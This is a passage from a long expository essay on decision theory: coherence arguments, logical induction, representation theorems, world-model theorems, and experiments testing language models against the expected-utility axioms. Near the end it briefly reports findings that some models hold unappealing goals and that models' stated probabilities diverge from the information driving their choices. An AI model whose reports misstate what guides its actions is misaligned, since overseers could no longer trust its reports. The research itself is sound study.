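Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought it was misleading to claim that there are no such theorems, since every theorem has assumptions and writers leave some of them out when they summarise it in English. To include the missing assumptions, he proposed saying that an agent that has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximising expected utility. Thornley accepted this statement, and the two agreed that such theorems alone can't show that AI systems will have goals. Another reader doubted that completeness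 is realistic, because working out every comparison takes computation. A defender of the assumption asked for an example of a powerful and useful system without complete preferences, and others pointed to the alignment researcher John Wentworth's model of a market or committee that makes a trade only if no member objects.

Wald's geometry applies to such a committee too, if we give each member a separate coordinate in each state. Suppose the committee settles on one policy in advance, and no alternative is at least as good for every member in every state and better for some member in some state. The hyperplane then gives a weight to each pair of member and state, and the policy maximises the weighted sum. So the committee's policy in any one problem looks like the choice of an expected-utility maximiser. We can see the gap in its preferences only by comparing problems. The committee may refuse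 to swap the umbrella for the raincoat and a dollar in one problem, and refuse to swap the raincoat for the umbrella and a dollar in another. No single utility function that increases with money fits both refusals.

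## Logical induction: the betting argument weakened for limited reasoners

Real agents don't have enough computation to rank every pair of options, or to obey the laws of probability. Under those laws, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. Any statement implies a provable one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies every provable statement, and they must all have probability 1, just as it does. Calculation can prove or disprove that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, so an agent who obeys the laws must be certain whether it is before calculating a single digit.

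*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) begins with conjectures that mathematicians believe on a good deal of evidence but have not proved. For example, Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes seemed to support the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. But by the laws of probability, learning Zhang's result should have changed nothing, because it was provable all along and so should already have had probability 1.

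This *logical uncertainty* differs from the walker's uncertainty about the weather. Suppose we know which program a computer runs but not what it will print. If the input was set by a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin to know the output. If we know the input and just haven't worked out the result, thinking for longer is enough.

The ordinary Dutch book argument makes no allowance for the second case. If A is false, a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can sell the agent a ticket on A at any price above zero, and the ticket loses in every state because π has the same digits in all of them. The bookmaker only has to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits this observation to the philosopher Ellery Eells. Eells and Ian Hacking had both called for a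 weaker version of the argument, with a standard that a reasoner could meet without knowing all of logic.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant et al.'s "Logical Induction" replaces the bookmaker with a stock market. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical statement and must buy or sell at that price. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly outputs the statements it has proved.

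A *trader* is a rule for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. Its strategy for day *n* must be computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. At any time, the trader's holdings have a range of *plausible* values, one for each way of assigning true or false to statements that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a *logical inductor*.

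Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover publishes a proof on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on every share is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If "B or C" is provable but neither B nor C is, ten shares of B at 20 cents and ten of C at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every plausible case.

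Under this criterion, a reasoner may lose a finite amount to any trader, so mistakes on a finite number of days don't violate it. The reasoner may also lose to someone who knows digits of π that no trader can compute in time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore call the criterion a weakening of the ban on Dutch books. It is weaker because it limits who may bet, but it is stricter about what counts as beating the reasoner. A Dutch book has to win in every state, whereas a trader with limited risk needs only some plausible case in which its gains are unlimited.

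For example, suppose the price of a statement that can't be proved or refuted falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on, without spending more than a dollar in total. If the statement is true, the value of these shares grows without limit, and no proof can rule that out. So a logical inductor can't let the price fall to zero, even though the walker who gave away a ticket on rain was safe from the ordinary Dutch book.

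### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion, whatever the theorem prover. The main difficulty is that the traders respond to the same prices that the program sets. For example, a technique of Kurt Gödel's makes it possible to write the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" in arithmetic. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above would make money at every price. By definition, a trader's orders must therefore change continuously with the prices. Between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is then a price at which it does neither.

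The algorithm works as follows:

1. It lists every polynomial-time trader by going through all pairs of a program and a time limit.
2. For each trader and each whole number of dollars *b*, it makes a copy that places the same orders, but scales down any that could take its total losses beyond *b*.
3. It combines the copies into one *trading firm*, in which the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has weight 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>. Trader *k* joins on day *k*.
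4. It looks for prices at which the firm can't profit. Imagine raising the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowering the price of whatever it wants to sell, within the range from 0 to $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some prices stay the same under this adjustment. At those prices the firm either doesn't trade or buys only at $1 and sells only at 0, so it can't gain whatever turns out to be true. The program searches for prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*.

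The firm's total gains therefore stay below $1, and the weights limit its members' combined losses to $2. Suppose the third trader on the list never risks as much as $4. The firm carries out 1/128 of this trader's trades, so if the trader had gained $384 since joining, it would have earned the firm $3. Even after losses of $2 elsewhere, the firm would be $1 ahead, which is impossible. A similar limit applies to every trader whose risk is bounded, so none of them exploits the market.

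But these limits are very loose. They double with each place on the list, so the thousandth trader's limit in dollars has about 300 digits. If only a trader far down the list can detect a pattern, the reasoner may go on ignoring it for an extremely long time.

### What a logical inductor learns

Most of the proofs about logical inductors describe a trader who would profit if the claim were false. For instance, the price of every statement eventually settles, because if it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The final prices also obey the laws of probability. If additivity failed for two mutually exclusive statements, a trader could make the same three trades the bookmaker made with drizzle, downpour and rain, and repeat them every day.

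A logical inductor also has to recognise patterns before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but runs so slowly that the theorem prover takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> days to confirm this for the *n*th input. The statement "the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2" is still easy to write down, so its price on day *n* must approach $1 as *n* grows. Otherwise a trader could buy an underpriced share, wait for the proof, and buy another. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

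Some sequences have no pattern that a trader can use. Suppose certain digits of π are too far along for anyone to calculate in time, and no trader can pick out positions where a 7 is more or less common than one in ten. The price of "this digit is a 7" must then approach 10 cents. If it stayed at 8 cents, a trader could buy a few shares at a time and wait for the results before buying more. A thousand shares would cost $80 and bring in about $100. Once the theorem prover settles a digit, the price of the statement about it goes to 0 or $1, the only values the ordinary laws would have allowed from the start.

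The statement about its own price causes no contradiction either. If we write a new version for each day, the price of each version on its own day approaches 50 cents as the days go on, and stays so close that no trader can profit by predicting which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

These results don't establish how long the learning takes. No program can calculate, for every provable statement, a deadline after which its price will stay within a given distance of $1. Such a program would let us test whether any statement is provable, by searching for a proof and for a missed deadline at the same time. A provable statement has a proof, and an unprovable one eventually misses a deadline, because its final price is below $1. But there is no general test for provability in a theory strong enough to describe computer programs.

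Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. It lacks some of the rest. For example, it can't focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision, and it never becomes certain of a true generalisation that has no proof, however many cases it checks. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and compare it with Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which can't be computed but has influenced practical methods.

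Other researchers had tried to relax the laws of probability so that when one statement implies another, the implication constrains their probabilities only after someone has proved it. This leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof. Garrabrant and his co-authors instead weakened the argument for the laws, and their traders constrain the prices before any proof appears. Reading the laws alone wouldn't have suggested this approach, because the bookmaker's unlimited knowledge of logic is a premise of the argument and isn't stated in the laws.

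### Can the same be done for preference?

Demski hoped to repeat this success for all of decision theory. In 2017 he proposed justifying as many of its axioms as possible with money pumps and Dutch books, then relaxing those arguments for agents with limited computation, as logical induction had done for belief.

Garrabrant replied that he wasn't optimistic. He divided decision theory into expected-utility theory, which concerns preferences among possible worlds, and "naturalised" decision theory, which concerns an agent inside the world it is making decisions about. He considered the first well understood and the second much harder. A weaker Dutch book was the right tool for logical uncertainty, because logical uncertainty is roughly what probability theory becomes when computation is limited. But Garrabrant didn't think that limiting the computation in expected-utility theory would tell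 an agent how to reason about a world that contains it. He expected Demski's project to yield, at best, preferences among worlds that include the agent, and thought that existing expected-utility theory combined with a logical inductor could nearly provide those already.

Garrabrant also doubted that thinking about Dutch books had led to logical induction. Perhaps any good theory can be given a formal justification afterwards, without the justification having helped to create it. This objection is weaker, because in the 2016 paper he and his co-authors had called Dutch book arguments "a key inspiration" for their criterion, and in his reply to Demski he admitted that he didn't stand behind the objection very much. Demski answered that a justification can be fruitful even if it comes later. His tentative example was a family of machine-learning methods that separate two classes of data by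 the widest possible margin. The theory that explained why they work then helped people to invent other methods.

Demski denied that expected utility was well enough understood, because the two best-known arguments for it each assume what the other is meant to prove. He didn't expect to solve Garrabrant's harder problem. His most concrete hope was for a decision theory under logical uncertainty that stays consistent over time and has no setting for how long to run the logical inductor. Without such a theory, an agent that consults an inductor has to stop it and act, and the agent's plans may depend on when it stops the inductor.

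Another commenter warned of what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith called an *inscription error*, in which a theorist writes assumptions into a system and then treats them as discoveries. The commenter suspected that money-pump and Dutch book arguments do this when applied to agents in the physical world. The arguments assume unlimited computation and a view of the world from outside, and from these derive that the agent must have a utility function over everything that happens. Demski's later proofs are open to a similar complaint, because his derivation of the expected-utility formula depends heavily on his assumptions about how the agent values contracts. But the commenter saw the danger as a reason to re-examine the arguments, which Demski also wanted to do.

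Logical induction avoids only one of the two assumptions, that of unlimited computation. A logical inductor can form accurate beliefs about its own prices, but it makes no decisions, so it doesn't have to work out how its choices would affect a world that contains it.

### What came of the two programmes

Demski completed the first stage of his plan in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*. The result was Jeffrey's theory with infinitesimals added, and he conceded that such a small generalisation supported Garrabrant's view. He had meant to go on to agents with limited processing power, but gave up the approach a year later. More recent theorems don't cover such agents either. Pedersen and Alexander's 2025 result places no limit on the agent's computation, and the 2026 theorem about a leader choosing a successor still takes the lotteries as given.

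Researchers have also worked directly on the problem that Garrabrant considered harder. Herrmann's philosophy dissertation, *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023), is on this subject, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats the agent as part of the universe it predicts. Work on infra-Bayesianism produced a working agent and a polynomial-time learner in 2026, but only for narrow classes of problems. The harder problem is therefore still open, as Garrabrant expected. Yet this work lends some support to Demski's method, because infra-Bayesian agents use the maxmin rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived by weakening an axiom decades before Kosoy used it for this purpose.

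## Whether fitting a theorem shows that an agent has beliefs

A logical inductor's degrees of belief can be read directly from the prices it sets, whereas in Savage's theorem and others that start from preference, they have to be inferred from the agent's choices. These theorems prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as having probabilities and maximising expected utility. Critics object that this doesn't show that the agent has those probabilities or ought to have them.

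Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can describe a cash machine as a bank teller who never tires of work. They also imagine a Sherlock Holmes who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants to endanger her, yet he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem uses only his preferences, so it assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow.

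### The same choices on three scales

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argues that preferences that fit probabilistic beliefs also fit beliefs that break the laws of probability. Zynda's example replaces each probability *p* with 9*p* + 1. Meacham and Weisberg add a nonlinear scale, 1/(1 − *p*) − 2.

| Proposition | *p* | 9*p* + 1 | 1/(1 − *p*) − 2 |
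|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rain | 0.4 | 4.6 | −0.33 |
| Dry | 0.6 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Certain | 1 | 10 | infinite |

Zynda's rule of choice multiplies the belief 9*p* + 1 by the utility *u* in each column and then subtracts *u*. This leaves 9*pu*, so every act scores nine times its expected utility. On the last scale, the walker converts a belief *b* back into the weight 1 − 1/(*b* + 2) before taking the weighted sum. Beliefs on that scale can be negative, have no upper limit and aren't additive, so they break all three laws.

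The usual argument is that rational agents satisfy the axioms, that anyone who satisfies them can be described as having probabilities, and that rational agents therefore have probabilities. The philosopher Alan Hájek responded with an argument of the same form that nobody would accept. Anyone who satisfies the axioms can also be described as having beliefs on Zynda's scale, so by the same reasoning, rational agents have beliefs that break the laws of probability.

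David Christensen tried to repair the argument with a norm that connects belief to preference. If you believe one proposition more strongly than another, you ought to prefer a prize you win if the first is true to the same prize if the second is true. As Meacham and Weisberg reply, this norm excludes none of the scales in the table, because all of them put rain below dry weather.

The scales may be only different notations, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Zynda takes this view and concludes that the only real features of a person's beliefs are those that all the scales share. On this view, it is a fact that the walker thinks dry weather more likely than rain, but not that they think it 0.2 more likely. Only de Finetti's conditions on "more probable than" remain from the laws of probability, and the counterexample with five states showed that these conditions are weaker than the full laws.

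Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves too little. People would choose at once between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would take longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that the last two beliefs are close in strength, which an ordering can't express. The objection is weaker if the agent satisfies Savage's axioms. Every scale preserves the walker's choices between bets on rain and bets on coin tosses, and these choices show quite precisely how confident the walker is of rain.

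Some rival descriptions differ in more than notation. The descriptions of the patient awaiting an operation differ on whether failure is as likely as success, and those of Jeffrey's agent on whether rain is as likely as dry weather.

### Belief as whatever explains choice

Ramsey took the strength of a belief to be, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold more generally that a mental state is whatever has the right causes and effects. On such a view, the story about Holmes makes no sense, because if thoughts of endangering Adler have no influence on what he prefers, they aren't his beliefs and desires.

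Meacham and Weisberg argue that inferring an agent's beliefs from the theorem requires a further assumption, which they call *Representation Accuracy*. It is the assumption that if an agent's preferences fit a unique probability function and utility function, these functions describe its actual beliefs and desires. This is either a claim about psychology or a definition, and they object to both interpretations.

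The claim that people choose by maximising expected utility lacks psychological support. Many people will cross town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer, which is hard to explain as maximising expected utility. Other theories, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, predict human choices better. People also act on emotions that conflict with their beliefs. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. A defender can restrict the claim to agents who satisfy the axioms, but psychologists have never studied such an agent and have no evidence about what goes on in its mind.

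If Representation Accuracy is a definition, the theory's advice to maximise expected utility is empty, because anyone who has beliefs and utilities in the defined sense already follows it, and anyone who violates the axioms has no such beliefs and utilities.

Functionalists have a stronger position if they count all the effects of belief, including what people say, what surprises them and what they fear. But preferences are then only part of the evidence, so a theorem about preferences can't settle what someone believes.

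A defender can point out that the probabilistic description is simpler than the others in the table, since it needs no subtraction or conversion, but this is only a reason to choose its units. Suppose two programs always choose alike, and one stores 0.4 for rain while the other stores 4.6. A programmer could tell them apart, yet it would be odd to say that only the first has a coherent belief about rain. Where the descriptions really disagree, simplicity is weak evidence. For example, it is simpler to suppose that the patient values $100 equally whether the operation fails or succeeds, but the patient may still need the money more after a failure.

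One can also make the weaker claim that a rational agent acts *as if* it had probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg think this only repeats the argument's premise, because acting as if one had probabilities amounts to satisfying the axioms, which the argument already assumes a rational agent does. They are right that the theorem then adds no justification, but it is still useful for predicting the agent, because it replaces a long list of preferences with a probability function and a utility function.

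### Starting from belief

Easwaran takes probability and utility as given and derives what an agent ought to prefer, so he doesn't have to infer beliefs from preferences. He starts from dominance and adds cases in which an agent ought to be indifferent. If an agent ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, then the agent ought to prefer A to C, so each new indifference extends the ranking.

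To see how this might work for the walker, we can divide the states into five equally probable parts, two wet and three dry. Leaving the umbrella yields utilities of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Suppose the walker ought to be indifferent when utility moves between equally probable parts. Then leaving the umbrella is exactly as good as getting 0.6 in every part. Carrying it yields 0.7 in every part, which dominates 0.6, so the walker ought to carry it.

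At each stage, Easwaran checks that no new indifference conflicts with a preference already required. This proves that the theory's preferences are consistent, which a representation theorem assumes. Someone with Allais's preferences can replace the indifference they reject without proving a new theorem from the beginning. The theory also orders acts instead of assigning each one a number, which allows for infinite goods. In one of Easwaran's examples, a person entering heaven chooses how good each of infinitely many days will be, and no assignment of real numbers matches the natural ranking of these choices.

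This approach needs a separate argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability, and Easwaran looks to Joyce's argument from accuracy for one. It also needs a scale of utility. It doesn't help an observer who wants to infer an agent's beliefs from its behavior alone.

### A model recovered from competence

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from an agent's success instead of its consistency. They prove that anyone who knows how a sufficiently capable agent responds to its goals can work out how its environment behaves.

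The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to the next with fixed chances, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent stands outside the environment, sees its current state and doesn't randomise. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent's *failure rate* is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability *p*, with an error of at most

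√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose a robot can push a sticking door, which opens with probability *p* each time. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times;
- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot must press a button before it starts pushing, so the colour it picks shows which result is more likely. If *p* is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. So as we raise *k* from zero, a perfect robot presses red up to *k* = 2 and green from *k* = 3, and we estimate *p* as 3/10.

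An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, and the formula gives an upper bound on the resulting error. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because each push counts as two steps and the button as one. At that depth, the error is at most 0.14 for a perfect robot. With a thousand pushes, it is at most 0.014 for a perfect robot and at most 0.046 for one with a failure rate of 0.9.

The agent need not know about rare events. If the door opens once in two thousand pushes, a perfect robot with a goal of a thousand pushes presses green for every *k*, as it would if the door never opened.

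Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error was still low and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth that the agents could handle well.

The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent's choices can show that one action is at least as likely as another to reach a goal. But the same choices would also be optimal in an environment where every action has the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects, so they put no limit on any single probability. Savage could get numbers from one-off choices because the walker compared rain with the results of coin tosses, a role that the repeated pushes play here.

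Probability is an input to this theorem. The environment has real chances, and they define success. The observer also knows the agent's goal. This makes it the easier of Levine's two cases, in which someone who knows an agent's utilities infers its beliefs.

### Simpler goals and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, if their failure rate is below ½. At ½, the robot could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin for every *k*, and its choices would reveal nothing.

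Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. We can ask the robot to choose between the door opening on the next push and the door staying shut for several pushes in a row. If *p* is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.34, so a perfect robot chooses the failures. The chance of four is 0.24, so it then chooses the opening. Those two choices show that *p* is between 0.276 and 0.318. With goals like these, the error falls roughly in proportion to log *n*/*n*, faster than the original bound.

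The theorem still holds if the robot can't tell which state it is in, as long as its goals concern the real states. Once it has pressed a button, the robot does as well as possible by moving at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually push the door enough times. It can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that penalising delay might make the theorem false. The theorem does fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without any information about the chances.

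### Competence or coherence

Competence has advantages as a premise because it is measurable and excludes agents that are coherent but badly wrong. For example, a walker who is certain of sunshine in the monsoon can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Richens and colleagues add that one may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

But the goals in the proof are very close to questions about the odds. Pressing a button is a bet on how often the door will open, and the robot that can't see its surroundings needs no other skill. Unsurprisingly, an agent that makes such bets well has information about the odds. We can learn much about practical agents from the theorem only if ordinary long tasks test knowledge of the odds about as finely. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would also work, but their proof uses these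 either-or goals.

The theorem partly answers the "as if" objection, because the number it recovers approximates the door's actual chance of opening and so doesn't depend on a choice of scale for belief. But a table that lists the right button for every goal would pass the same test. Richens and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything about its environment. The robot might store 0.3, or 3.7 on Zynda's scale, or no number for the door.

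They also give a version about the agent's own beliefs. If the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, the same method recovers that model, even if the model is inaccurate. This version requires less than Savage's theorem, because the agent needs no complete ranking of acts and may plan imperfectly. But it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is much like assuming Representation Accuracy.

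Other researchers look for evidence inside the agent. They find activity in a neural network that seems to represent some state of the world, alter that activity, and check whether the network then acts as though the world had changed. This test could distinguish the robot from the table, and Holmes before the blow from Holmes after it. Richens and colleagues warn that it can also be circular, because expecting the agent to adapt correctly to such changes comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model.

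## Tests of language models against the theorems

Language models are convenient subjects for decision theory because they answer as many questions as researchers care to ask. The questions depend on which theorem researchers start from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, so researchers state the chances in the prompt and observe the model's choices. De Finetti's takes the value of the stakes as given, so they ask the model for probabilities and don't need it to make choices. In a test in the spirit of Savage's theorem, they have to infer both probability and utility from the model's choices. The same model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

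### Theorems for finite data

Savage's axioms concern preferences between every conceivable pair of acts, and no experiment can collect all of those preferences. Some of the axioms, such as continuity, rule out nothing when the set of options is finite. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) therefore proposes testing language models with theorems about finite data. Each theorem states a condition that a finite list of answers satisfies if and only if some probability function, some utility function or some pair of the two could have produced those answers. A computer can check the condition without an answer key.

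For probabilities, the theorem is de Finetti's, and Andrews turns it into a score by having a computer search for the most profitable Dutch book. The model states a probability *pᵢ* for each event. A bettor then chooses a stake *bᵢ*, which is positive for a bet on the event and negative for a bet against it. The bettor's profit in a given state is

Σ *bᵢ*(1ᵢ − *pᵢ*),

where 1ᵢ is 1 if event *i* happens in that state and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee in every state when the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

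The walker who believes in rain and in no rain to degree 0.6 each scores 0.10. The bettor stakes half a unit against each. Whatever the weather, the bettor wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 on the event that doesn't happen and loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on the one that does, a net gain of 0.10. The walker who assigned 0.3 to drizzle, 0.3 to a downpour and 0.5 to rain scores only 0.033, because the gap is half as large (0.1 instead of 0.2) and the bettor has to spread the same total stake over three bets instead of two.

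Andrews also uses a theorem that does not involve probability, published by the economist Sydney Afriat in 1967. An agent that buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. Afriat proved that a utility function fits a list of purchases if and only if these revealed preferences never form a cycle in which some purchase cost more than the next bundle would have. Economists score violations by how far they must shrink the agent's budgets before the inconsistencies disappear. A score of 0.95 means shrinking them by 5 per cent. According to Andrews, Chen and colleagues found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 in 2023, higher than those of people in comparable experiments. But their tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, which left few opportunities to detect inconsistent choices.

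### Choices with stated chances

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) wrote questions to test completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored models by the share of their decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models that reason before answering scored consistently higher than models that don't, across several families and sizes. The models without reasoning failed so often that Tak and colleagues thought it pointless to estimate their utilities. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) similarly found that 20 models choosing between risky prospects fell into a cluster of reasoning models and a cluster of conversational models.

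Tak and colleagues studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When it chose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble with a stated chance, it almost always took the option with the higher average payoff. Its estimated utility was close to linear in money, and it weighted outcomes by close to their stated chances. But it strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50 per cent chance to one with an unknown chance. This preference fits Savage's theory only if the model believed the unknown chance was below 50 per cent, which a test with stated chances can't show.

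Another test added emotional descriptions to the prompt. When these described even mild fear, the model never gambled, but its score on the axioms fell only modestly. The axioms require an agent's choices to be consistent with each other, so its willingness to take risks can change completely with little effect on its score.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between assets described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and they avoided assets with a lower return and a higher risk. But moving an asset to a different place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly worse third asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. These changes affected which asset a model chose only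 when the two were nearly equal in value.

Transitivity is much less reliable when the options are harder to compare. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pairs of short stories, each about the violation of a moral principle, and asked them to choose the worse violation. The six sets of stories differed in severity, and each model saw every set in two orders, for a total of 60 tests. In 36 tests, a single ranking of the principles predicted the model's more probable choice in every pair. The model followed that ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair in only 8 tests. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the pattern of transitivity violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked the violation of a principle as the worst in one order and the second least bad in the other.

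When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all twelve tests, four of the five models had transitive rankings, and these four rankings were nearly identical. For three of the four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual tests. Averaging over prompts before testing an axiom can therefore produce a stable set of values that the model doesn't show in any single setting. The five models answered without reasoning, so the results may understate what reasoning models can do.

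Researchers disagree about whether large models have coherent goals. Andrews reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025), working on "utility engineering", found that larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms and sometimes have unappealing goals. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found substantial incoherence in stress tests, and Andrews considers the strength of the original finding contested. The results on moral choices and on assets suggest that both sides could be partly right, because a model may be coherent about money but not about values, or coherent only on average.

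### Stated probabilities

A model that ranks lotteries well may still state probabilities that contradict each other. According to Andrews, Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast logically related events, such as an event and its negation, or two events and their conjunction. They measured inconsistency by arbitrage, meaning the improvement in forecasting performance that an adversary could guarantee by adjusting the model's answers. The forecasts were substantially inconsistent even when the models reasoned at length. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Another group later found that training a model to forecast accurately made it more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency.

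In *Beyond Calibration* (September 2026), Li, He and Li tested models against the laws of probability one at a time. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked for the probability that it applied and, separately, for the probability that it didn't. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model without reasoning. They measured Qwen's probabilities both from its internal probability of answering "yes" and from the number it wrote when asked for one.

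| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Both answers on the same side of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 7% |
| Qwen, probability of "yes" | 0.293 | 0.74 | 42% |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 12% |

For a statement and its negation, Andrews's score is half the distance between 1 and the sum of their probabilities. The average scores are therefore 0.03 for Jev, 0.15 for Qwen's probability of "yes" and 0.06 for its written probability, compared with 0.10 for the walker. Jev's violations were about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

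Qwen's two rows show a problem that de Finetti's theorem doesn't address. The theorem starts with a single set of betting quotients, but different ways of extracting them from a language model can give different sets. Judged by its probability of answering "yes", Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Its written probabilities erred in the opposite direction on average. Neither set of numbers is obviously what the model believes, unless one of them also explains what the model does.

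### Stated beliefs and choices

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of completing a task and decided whether to accept a contract to do it. They accepted roughly when their estimate was above a threshold, so the researchers could treat the estimates as probabilities and calculate a utility function for each model. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also asks models for their beliefs before inferring their utilities, because choices alone don't determine both. Both studies assume that a model's stated probability is close to the one that guides its choice.

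Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested that assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). They gave cases from four medical tasks to GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate one, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. The tests don't specify the model's utilities, and they allow some randomness in its choices, but the stated probability must meet two conditions.

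The first requirement is that the stated probability include all the model's information that bears on the choice. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30 per cent probability of having a condition, and diagnoses it in twenty of them. If those twenty turn out to have the condition more often than the other eighty, the model's choices used information that the stated probability left out. This happened in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the amount left out was moderate for most models. Using the choice along with the stated probability to predict the true condition, instead of the stated probability alone, reduced the error by 15 per cent on average for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for each of the others.

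The second requirement is that a higher stated probability should move the model towards actions that are better if the patient has the condition. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this requirement, and six were compatible with a weaker version. The remaining one, Llama on the fever task, violated even the weaker version.

Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent's answers meet both requirements if and only if some nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs could have given them. The proof assumes that utilities don't vary from patient to patient. Without that assumption, any set of choices would fit the stated beliefs, for much the same reason that state-dependent utilities leave Savage's probabilities undetermined.

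They also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, a patient's overall probability of disease should be the average of the probabilities with and without a further finding, weighted by how likely the finding is to be present or absent. Most models violated this rule much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the choice tests didn't necessarily do well here. One would expect this, because the theorems that connect probabilities to action have different premises from those that require probabilities to be coherent.

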